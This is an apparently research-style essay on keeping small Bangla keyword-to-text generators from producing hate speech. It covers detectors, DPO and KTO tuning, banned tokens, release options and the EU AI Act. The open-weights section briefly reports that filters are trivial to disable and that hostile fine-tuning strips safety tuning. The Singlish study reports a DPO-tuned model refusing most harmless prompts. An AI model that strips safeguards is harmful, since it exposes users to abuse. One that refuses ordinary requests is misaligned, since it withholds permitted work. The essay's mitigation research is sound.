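Better coverage can also do harm, because a detector with the errors described above can silence the people it is supposed to protect. Muhammad and colleagues write that parts of the Global South have suffered from both a lack of moderation and censorship by keyword matching. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective too often flagged harmless text by African Americans and gay people while missing much of the hate against marginalised groups.

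These critics still see a use for detection. Tonneau and colleagues reject fully automatic removal of posts and favour human review, despite its cost and the distress it can cause reviewers. They also recommend prevention, such as asking users to reconsider a harmful post before publishing it. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. It should take into account who is speaking and about whom, and its score should reflect how far people agree that a text is harmful. Its developers should publish separate results for every language, define harm with the affected communities, and submit to independent audits.

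Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement to consider the speaker means collecting personal data about the people whom a leak would hurt most. A text generator largely avoids this problem, since its sentences have no human speaker and blocking a sentence does not delete anybody's post. A detector could instead use the list of keywords, which the software already has, to distinguish a slur that the user typed from one that the model added.

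If a detector overreacts to dialect or to the names of minorities, it will block more harmless sentences from somebody in Chittagong or a Hindu community group than from a sports reporter in Dhaka. An overall false positive rate would hide this difference, so a developer would have to measure the rate separately for each group of users and each topic.

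## Can the model itself be trained or steered away from harmful text?

Training some multilingual models on English examples alone can make them much less toxic in other languages. But the effect was weaker in languages with less training data, and none of the main studies tested Bangla or a generator that has to use given keywords.

### Learning from pairs

Most of the studies here use a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For an input x with a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss is

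L = −log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

P is the probability from the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before tuning. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy, because a smaller change is enough to lower the loss.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to log 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

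In ordinary fine-tuning on clean text, the slope for a slur is only its probability q. If a rejected output contains the slur, the slope under DPO is

β σ(−m) (1 − q)

where m is β times the bracket. At the start, with β = 0.1 and q at one in 100,000, this is about 0.05, or 5,000 times the slope in ordinary fine-tuning.

### English pairs and 17 languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* tested whether tuning on English pairs alone is enough to reduce toxicity in other languages. The team tuned six base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then sampled 25 continuations for each RTP-LX prompt in 17 languages, including English and Hindi. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation and the perplexity of the output under a separate model, where higher perplexity means less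 fluent text.

| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

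If every continuation carried the same risk, the mGPT result would mean that the risk per continuation fell from 2.5% to 0.16%. The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted under 2% of their parameters but retrained all the parameters of the two smallest models. This is encouraging for small teams, whose models are small enough to retrain in full. Tuning each of the two smallest models took less than 12 hours.

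The proposed explanation is that languages share the neurons that produce toxic words. Each feed-forward layer of the model computes a sum

output = Σ aⱼ vⱼ

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, which depends on the text so far, and vⱼ is a fixed vector that makes certain words more likely. Among mGPT's 196,608 neurons, the team found 36 that became active on toxic English prompts and whose vectors resembled toxic text. One of these vectors promoted sexual words in several languages at once. Turning the 36 activations down, with no training at all, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After DPO, the same neurons responded less to toxic prompts. The tuned model therefore seems to keep its toxic vocabulary but use it less.

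Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. The reduction in each language correlated strongly (0.73) with how well the model matched sentences in that language to their English translations. Hindi is the closest relative of Bangla among the 17 languages, so its weak result suggests that toxicity may not fall much in Bangla either.

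### What the transfer costs

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) used the same English pairs to compare DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which uses only good examples, on four instruction-tuned models. DPO reduced toxicity in all four models. Supervised fine-tuning increased it, both when trained on the preferred half of each pair and when trained on 95,000 non-toxic reader comments from news websites.

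The slopes above help explain why good examples alone did not reduce toxicity, but not why it increased. The increase may come from the loss of earlier safety training, as in the experiments with Dolly.

After DPO, the two Aya models wrote less fluently, and Llama 3.1 more often answered in the wrong language. In one example, tuning removed the toxicity from Llama 3.1's continuation of a German prompt but also switched it to another language. For the models other than Aya, toxicity fell more in languages with more text on the web (correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value). Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend tuning in the language that people will use, especially if it has little training data.

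Two annotators also read the most and least toxic continuations. In the least toxic ones, the models treated the abusive prompt as part of a quotation or headline, even after DPO. One tuned model continued a string of insults with "That's the message from a Canadian family". A news generator could reasonably do the same with an abusive keyword, since the insult would then be quoted. But these tests scored only the continuation, not the insults in the prompt. Key2Text includes the keyword in the sentence it generates, so a detector might still flag the result.

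### A test on mT5

Nearly all of these models are decoder-only, but *Breaking mBad!* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) included mT5-large, a bigger version of the mT5 in Key2Text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then scored the toxicity of its continuations of toxic prompts in seven languages from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning on English sentences, the average score fell from 24.5 to 9.8.

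The training language made almost no difference, with reductions ranging from 14.2 points for Arabic to 14.9 for Hindi. If the model were learning about toxicity, one would expect English sentences to help more in German than in Hindi. More likely, the model simply changed how it responded to the prompts. mT5 is pretrained to fill gaps in a text, not to continue a sentence, so almost any fine-tuning could have this effect. Its average perplexity on neutral sentences also rose from 70 to 105, which suggests that it became worse at ordinary language.

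The same training made Aya Expanse, a decoder-only model with 8 billion parameters, more toxic. After it was trained on 300 neutral English sentences, its average toxicity rose by two points on toxic prompts and doubled from 10.5 to 21.0 on neutral prompts. Clean examples alone are therefore an unreliable way to reduce toxicity. Key2Text's training data are probably nearly all clean already, so a few hundred more clean texts would be unlikely to help.

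### Local data for Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used local data instead of relying on transfer. They worked on Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tuned SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on 25,000 prompts, half of them unsafe, built from local forum and Reddit posts. For the unsafe prompts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as good answers and SEA-Lion's original answers as bad ones.

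The harmless prompts had only a good answer, so DPO could not use them. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can, because it needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The name refers to two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With r = log (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)), and leaving out constant weights, KTO tries to maximise

σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer
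σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

where the reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from its frozen copy overall. The team tested the results on another 25,000 prompts, again half of them unsafe.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
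| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues attribute that figure to the combination in the last row. But a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. Even the least toxic version in the study, a KTO variant with a rate of 5.1%, achieved a reduction of only 90%. The abstract's figure may instead be the improvement in the refusal rate, which the paper's text gives as 99.5%.

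The 83% reduction could still be an underestimate. In the last row, toxic answers and refusals add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of answers were counted as both. The toxicity detector may have flagged refusals that mentioned the insult they were refusing to repeat, though an answer can also start with a refusal and then turn toxic. If all the refusals were harmless, at most 0.4% of answers would be toxic, and the reduction would be 99% after all.

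DPO made the model refuse most harmless prompts because its training prompts all called for a refusal. When Lim and colleagues also left harmless prompts out of KTO, the combined method refused 30.6% of harmless prompts, up from 1.0%. The harmless examples therefore mattered more than the choice of formula. A Bangla team would also need many harmless examples, especially on sensitive subjects.

Translation could supply some of the data, though not insults that are purely local. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered machine translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

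### Banned tokens

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and forbid certain words during decoding. The software sets the score of a forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. This requires a word list but no training or labelled text.

Banning a word is difficult because a token is often only part of one. Talukder and Shahariar show that their keyword extractor's tokeniser splits the name Mozaffar into three pieces, the first of which, *moja*, is also the Bangla word for a sock. The generators use different tokenisers, which also split rare words. If the name were a slur, banning its first piece would also ban the word for a sock. The software would have to allow the first two pieces and forbid the third only when it follows them.

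This more careful ban can miss inflected forms. Suppose a tokeniser splits *kukur* ("dog") into *ku* and *kur*, but *kukurer* ("of the dog") into *kuku* and *rer*. A ban on *kur* after *ku* would block *kukur* but not *kukurer*. The developer would need an entry for every ending, and sometimes several for one form, because a model can build the same word from different pieces.

It is more reliable to convert the tokens back into text at every step and drop any partial sentence that contains a listed word. But listing "dogs" would also stop Key2Text from writing about stray dogs, and a model that cannot call the strikers dogs may call them rats.

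A ban also conflicts with the task if the user enters a banned word as a keyword. The constrained beam search that Talukder and Shahariar tried requires the output to contain the keyword, so no sentence can satisfy both rules. The software should check the keywords first and tell the user if it cannot use one.

### Expert and anti-expert models

DExperts, one of the decoding-time methods surveyed by Dan and colleagues, uses two extra models to adjust every token's score. The expert is a model trained on harmless text, and the anti-expert is a model trained on toxic text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new score is

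z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. In terms of probabilities, this means

P′(a) ∝ P(a) × (P⁺(a) / P⁻(a))^α

Suppose the original model gives an insult a probability of 40%, the expert 5% and the anti-expert 80%, and the only alternative is a harmless word. With α = 1, the insult's weight is 0.4 × 0.05/0.8 = 0.025 and the harmless word's weight is 0.6 × 0.95/0.2 = 2.85, so the insult's probability falls to 0.9%. With α = 0.5, it falls to 7%.

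The method needs labelled text in the target language, though it doesn't require retraining the generator. Dan and colleagues call the lack of experts a central bottleneck and consider it impractical to build them for low-resource languages at scale. The method is more practical in Bangla than in most of these languages, because a developer could extract keywords from the harmless and the harmful comments in BanglaMultiHate and fine-tune a copy of BanglaT5 on each group. Since all the comments come from YouTube, the differences in style between comments and news should largely cancel out. Running three models would roughly triple the computation, which is manageable for models this small.

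This method would probably not stop a slur that the user entered as a keyword. Both copies would have learned to include their keywords, so both would give the slur a high probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities would be close to 1. The method could still make the rest of the sentence milder.

### Changing the model's internals

Soteria (2025) makes a more targeted change. It looks for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contribute most to harmful output in each language, then adjusts only those. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this drastically reduces policy violations and preserves language quality, even in low-resource languages. But finding the right heads presumably takes examples of harmful output in each language.

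Other methods in their review copy safety features from a model or language where safety training has worked. One identifies the layers that matter most for safety in a well-aligned model and transplants them into a model for a low-resource language. To use this method on Key2Text, a developer would need a safety-trained model with a compatible structure, but most such models are decoder-only chatbots, which are structured differently from Key2Text.

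### What could work for Key2Text

Of these methods, DPO with Bangla pairs looks the most promising. Its loss depends only on the probability of an output given an input, so it applies to encoder-decoder models unchanged. English pairs might help mT5, which can already write Bangla from English keywords, but they could also make it write in English. They would probably help BanglaT5 little, because it was trained on a Bangla corpus and is unlikely to share toxic neurons with English.

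Each pair would contain two sentences written from the same list of keywords. For "minister", "strikers" and "dogs", the rejected sentence could be "The minister knows the strikers are dogs" and the preferred one "The minister apologised for calling the strikers dogs". Both use every keyword, so the model would learn to report an insult rather than make one, without learning to ignore the user's keywords. If no decent sentence is possible, having the software reject the keywords would be better than training the model to leave them out.

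A team could take abusive sentences from existing datasets and have native speakers write a preferred version of each. The number of pairs needed is unclear, but Neplenbroek and colleagues saw toxicity fall after the first 10% to 30% of their training on about 25,000 pairs. If 2,500 Bangla pairs were enough and each took two minutes to write, the work would take about 83 hours.

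## What would a small team need to release such a model responsibly?

A team that runs its generator as an online service can add checks to the service, mostly with existing software. If the team instead uploads the model for download, it can't make anyone use those checks, but it can still test the model, describe the results on the model card and supply a filter.

Small newsrooms are likely users in both cases. In the Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive*, journalists and media experts from six countries describe building tools for languages that big technology companies have neglected. The Republic, a Nigerian outlet, is training a text-to-speech model on Hausa, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin, and El Surti in Paraguay is collecting recordings for a Guaraní chatbot. Neither tool is a keyword-to-text generator, but a newsroom that builds its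 own speech software might well download such a generator to draft captions or summaries.

### Checks before and after generation

A service built on Key2Text could handle each request in five steps.

1. The software compares the keywords with a word list. If it finds a slur, it tells the user that it can't use that word. If it finds the name of a minority or another sensitive subject, it carries on but marks the request as sensitive.
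2. The model writes a sentence.
3. A detector scores the sentence, with a lower threshold for sensitive requests.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the user sees the sentence. Otherwise the software withholds it, tries again or sends it to a person.
5. The software logs the keywords, the sentence, the score and the decision.

A reporter covering a hate speech trial may need to quote the slur, so a newsroom version should let an editor override the first step. Blocking the names of minorities would do more harm than good, since most news about them is harmless.

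Talukder and Shahariar already ran a similar loop to add missing keywords, and a harm check could go in the same place. Repeating the beam search from the Key2Text sample code would only produce the same sentence, and the second-best result may differ by only a word or two, so sampling is probably better for the retry.

Each retry can also produce a harmful sentence that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 160 harmful sentences, and their keywords lead to abuse 40% of the time. The second attempt would be harmful in 64 cases, and a detector that catches 80% would miss about 13 of them. If the software kept retrying until a sentence passed, about 20 harmful sentences would get through, so one retry is a sensible limit.

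### What the detector's errors add up to

Suppose the service produces 100,000 sentences and 200 of them are harmful, an invented rate of 0.2%. A detector with 80% recall catches 160 of these and misses 40. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4,990 of the 99,800 harmless sentences, so only about 3% of the sentences it flags are harmful. The table compares this detector with some alternatives.

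| Setup | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 5% false positive rate | 160 | 40 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 80% recall, 0.5% false positive rate | 160 | 40 | 499 | 24% |
| 60% recall, 0.5% false positive rate | 120 | 80 | 499 | 19% |
| Lower threshold for sensitive requests only | 150 | 50 | 582 | 20% |
| Second check on everything flagged | 144 | 56 | 499 | 22% |
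| Flag if either of two detectors does | 192 | 8 | 9,730 | 2% |

The second row requires a better detector. Raising the existing detector's threshold also reduces false alarms but lowers recall somewhat, as in the third row.

The fourth row shows the effect of using both thresholds if 2,000 of the requests are sensitive and account for 150 of the harmful sentences. Applying the lower threshold only to those requests catches nearly as much as applying it everywhere, with about an eighth of the false alarms. The real reduction would be smaller, because detectors raise more false alarms on sensitive subjects. But even if the detector wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sentences on these subjects, there would be only about 860 false alarms in total.

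In the fifth row, a second detector checks the 5,150 flagged sentences and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag quoted insults, and the second detector confirms half of the false alarms, 2,495 false alarms remain. A Bangla classifier followed by a language model with instructions about quotations would be a reasonable pair to test. The last row counts every sentence that either of two independent detectors flags. This misses very little harmful output, but someone has to handle nearly 10,000 flags.

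Whether 5,150 flags are too many depends on how fast they arrive. At ten seconds each, they take about 14 hours to read, which is too much for a small team if the service produces 100,000 sentences a day. A newsroom that generates 200 sentences a day would take 500 days to produce that many. It would see about ten flags a day, which take two minutes to read, and the detector would miss a harmful sentence about once every 12 days. An editor should be reading the drafts anyway and may catch that sentence too. The main risk is that the editor, seeing 31 false alarms for every correct flag, might get bored and start approving flagged sentences unread.

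A mediocre detector with a low threshold is acceptable in a newsroom's drafting tool, which can show a warning instead of blocking the sentence. A service that reaches the public directly needs more care. Tama Media, a West African outlet, has a fact-checking app in beta that answers users aloud in their own language, apparently with no editor in between. If a generator wrote such answers, it would be safer to withhold anything flagged.

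The log has to include some sentences that the detector passed so that the team can learn what the detector misses. Random sampling is slow. If 40 of the 94,850 sentences that pass are harmful, a reader would have to read about 2,400 to expect to find one. User complaints, sensitive requests and scores just under the threshold are better places to look. A newsroom's keywords can reveal unpublished stories, so the team should restrict access to the log and delete old entries.

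### Once the weights are public

None of these checks constrains someone who downloads the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. The detector is a separate program that they can leave out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters are valuable to release with a model but "trivial" for users to disable. They also point out that developers can't recall a model once people have copies.

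*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of open models must put more effort into training, because they lose most control over how people use the model. This would favour cleaning the data or tuning the model over adding a filter. But Casper and colleagues report that removing toxic text from training data does not seem to protect a model against later tampering, although removing a whole scientific field can. Safety tuning is also fragile. In independent tests, even the most resistant models have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Key2Text's mT5 took about two million steps to train on a gaming card, so several hundred steps would take minutes.

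Most users won't try to remove a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open models. For them the default matters most, and the sample code on the model card sets it. If the code for Key2Text loaded a filter and ran it on every sentence, people who copied it would get the filter automatically.

The team could also restrict who gets the model or what they may do with it.

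| Option | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The team keeps the weights and runs every check | Somebody has to pay for it and maintain it |
| Gated download | The team approves each user | An approved user can drop the filter or pass on a copy |
| Licence with use limits | It forbids harassment, for example | The team will rarely learn of a violation |
| Published filter | Willing users get protection at no cost | Anyone can leave it out |

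Gating Key2Text would take little work. Its Hugging Face page shows ten downloads in a month, so one person could easily answer every request. Casper and colleagues suggest limiting access before full release, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. A Bangla team could run the model as a service for two or three newsrooms, study the logs for a few months and then decide whether to upload the weights.

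Licences that restrict use have become fairly common. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports them on 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. These must be shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence, since 61.5% of all 1.7 million models would be over a million. Supporters of open source object that such restrictions contradict the freedom to run software for any purpose.

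Enforcement is the bigger problem. McDuff and colleagues say tools for tracking whether users obey these licences are "severely lacking", and expect academics and small organisations to have the most trouble. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that responsible-use licences can state expectations but can't control later harm on their own. A licence can also exclude legitimate users without stopping someone who wants to harass a minority, who will ignore it. Talukder and Shahariar intend Key2Text strictly for academic, non-commercial use, which seems to rule out any newspaper that sells subscriptions or advertising.

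### Deliberate misuse and recorded harm

Developers have already built a text generator meant to write hate speech in Filipino, the main language of the Philippines. They started with GPT-2 Tagalog, which was trained on Wikipedia and Philippine news, and fine-tuned it on hateful tweets, most of them political. They wanted more examples for training Filipino hate speech detectors, and they rule out using the model to spread hate on social media. The model has 110 million parameters and recently had four downloads in a month.

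Generating hateful text to train detectors is an accepted practice in research. In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and Nguyen (2023) turned a handful of hateful English examples into training data for Hindi and Vietnamese detectors, replacing the original targets with local ones. Languages with little labelled data stand to gain the most from this method. But a troll could use the same kind of model to produce hateful tweets, and no filter on the original news model would have prevented this, because the hate came from the new training data. A gated download seems the right choice for a model like this, since the few researchers who need it can request access.

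Recorded harm from small text generators in low-resource languages is very hard to find. There seems to be no published case of one insulting its users, putting a slur into a newspaper or supplying text for a hate campaign. This absence is weak evidence of safety, since a model with ten downloads a month has few chances to do damage and nobody is tracking how people use it. Harm from larger open models is well established. Casper and colleagues note that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

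Accidental harm to ordinary users is a more plausible risk with Key2Text than deliberate abuse in Bangla, because a person who can type "minister", "strikers" and "dogs" can write the insult without the tool. A filter can reduce the accidental harm.

### What release norms ask for

Hugging Face's model card template asks developers to test for limitations, vulnerabilities and biases and to document what they find, according to *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025). Of 456,545 models ready to use in June 2024, only 15.9% had a documented evaluation and only 2.2% had documented risks. In a smaller set of 7,902 open-source models, those with an evaluation were much more likely to have documented risks as well. But among 789 models on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks, perhaps because developers who compete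 on accuracy see little reward for listing faults.

The 2.2% is far below the roughly 17% that other studies found for limitations, mainly because the studies counted different things. Liang and colleagues looked only at models with a card, which were fewer than half of all models in 2022. About 7% of all models had a section on limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* covers only models with more than 100 downloads, and its extraction tool evidently misses some content. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of 97,940 models, although Liang and colleagues had analysed many such sections. The paper's 16.7% for limitations may therefore be too low.

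The same study found that limitations were documented for 61.6% of text generators whose pages named both a paper and a dataset, compared with 6.7% of those whose pages named neither. Developers who write papers have usually thought about limitations and can copy them to the model's page. For Key2Text, this would mean copying one sentence about slang, hate speech and adult text from the paper to the card.

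Conferences ask for disclosure too. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs several of the field's main conferences, has authors report on a checklist whether they discussed the risks of their work and how they checked their data for offensive content. A different organisation runs LREC, where Talukder and Shahariar presented, but their paper has the same kind of limitations and ethics sections. The custom of writing these sections may be the only reason the gap is public knowledge. But such a checklist does not require anyone to close the gap, and it does not affect developers who upload a model without a paper.

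### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act has duties for providers of general-purpose models, and these almost certainly don't reach Key2Text. The news site PPC Land reports that the guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training for models that generate text. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. Key2Text's mT5 has about 600 million parameters. At roughly 50 tokens per pair, two passes over 2 million pairs come to 200 million tokens, so C is about 7 × 10¹⁷, or 140,000 times below the threshold. A model of this size would have to process 28 trillion tokens to reach it.

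EU rules would not require a small team to add a filter, even if it started from a larger model. According to the technology site The Stack, a developer who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only by using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. According to the European Commission, ordinary providers must inform companies that build on their model and have a copyright policy, and only providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks.

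The Act's transparency rules are more relevant because they have no size threshold. They took effect in August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Providers of systems that generate text have to mark the output so that software can detect it, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which may cover Key2Text as it stands but not a commercial service based on it. Users of open weights can switch off marks that depend on the decoding method.

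The rules are easier for newsrooms to meet. Capital's *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze automat textele realizate cu AI*, a Romanian news report, explains that firms don't have to label everything they draft with AI. The Act also waives the label for texts on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed them and somebody takes editorial responsibility. It probably doesn't apply to a newsroom in Dhaka that serves only Bangladeshi readers. These rules only require disclosure that a machine wrote the text, so text containing a slur would comply if it had the correct watermark.

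### How much to ask of a small team

Some argue that unfiltered research models do a lot of good and little harm. Large companies have been slow to support many of these languages, and students or volunteers often fill the gap. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that thorough evaluation could be "especially untenable" for such teams. The models' users are short of resources too. Jaemark Tordecilla, a media adviser in the Philippines, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms of five people "desperately need" AI tools but miss out because of the languages they work in. If every release required a full safety programme, many of these languages would get no model at all.

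The other side holds that Bangla speakers deserve the same protection as English speakers, and that a bad sentence can do more damage to a newsroom that publishes in a small language. Daria Minsky, a Belarusian media specialist, told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms using the regime's preferred spelling, "Belorussian", risk losing their audience and reputation. An ethnic slur certainly carries the same risk. Foreign companies are unlikely to know which words are dangerous in Barishal or Kano, so if local developers don't check for them, probably nobody will.

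Round-the-clock moderation, tamper-resistant training and the tests that frontier developers run make no sense for a model with ten downloads a month, but the basic precautions take little time. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a detailed model card of about 600 words took 40 minutes to write, and adding such cards was followed by a moderate rise in downloads. Reading 1,000 random outputs and another 500 on sensitive subjects takes about four hours. Together, the card and the reading take about five hours, which is little for a project that had three people judge 1,000 test items from both models. Connecting a filter to the sample code might add a few days, or longer in a language without a ready-made detector.

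It seems fair to expect the card and the reading from anyone who uploads a generator, including a student. The organisation that offers the model to the public should run the full set of checks, because it knows its readers and benefits from the tool. A newsroom that logs its detector's mistakes also collects labelled sentences in edited Bangla or Hausa, which existing datasets lack. It could share those that are harmless to publish with the developers.
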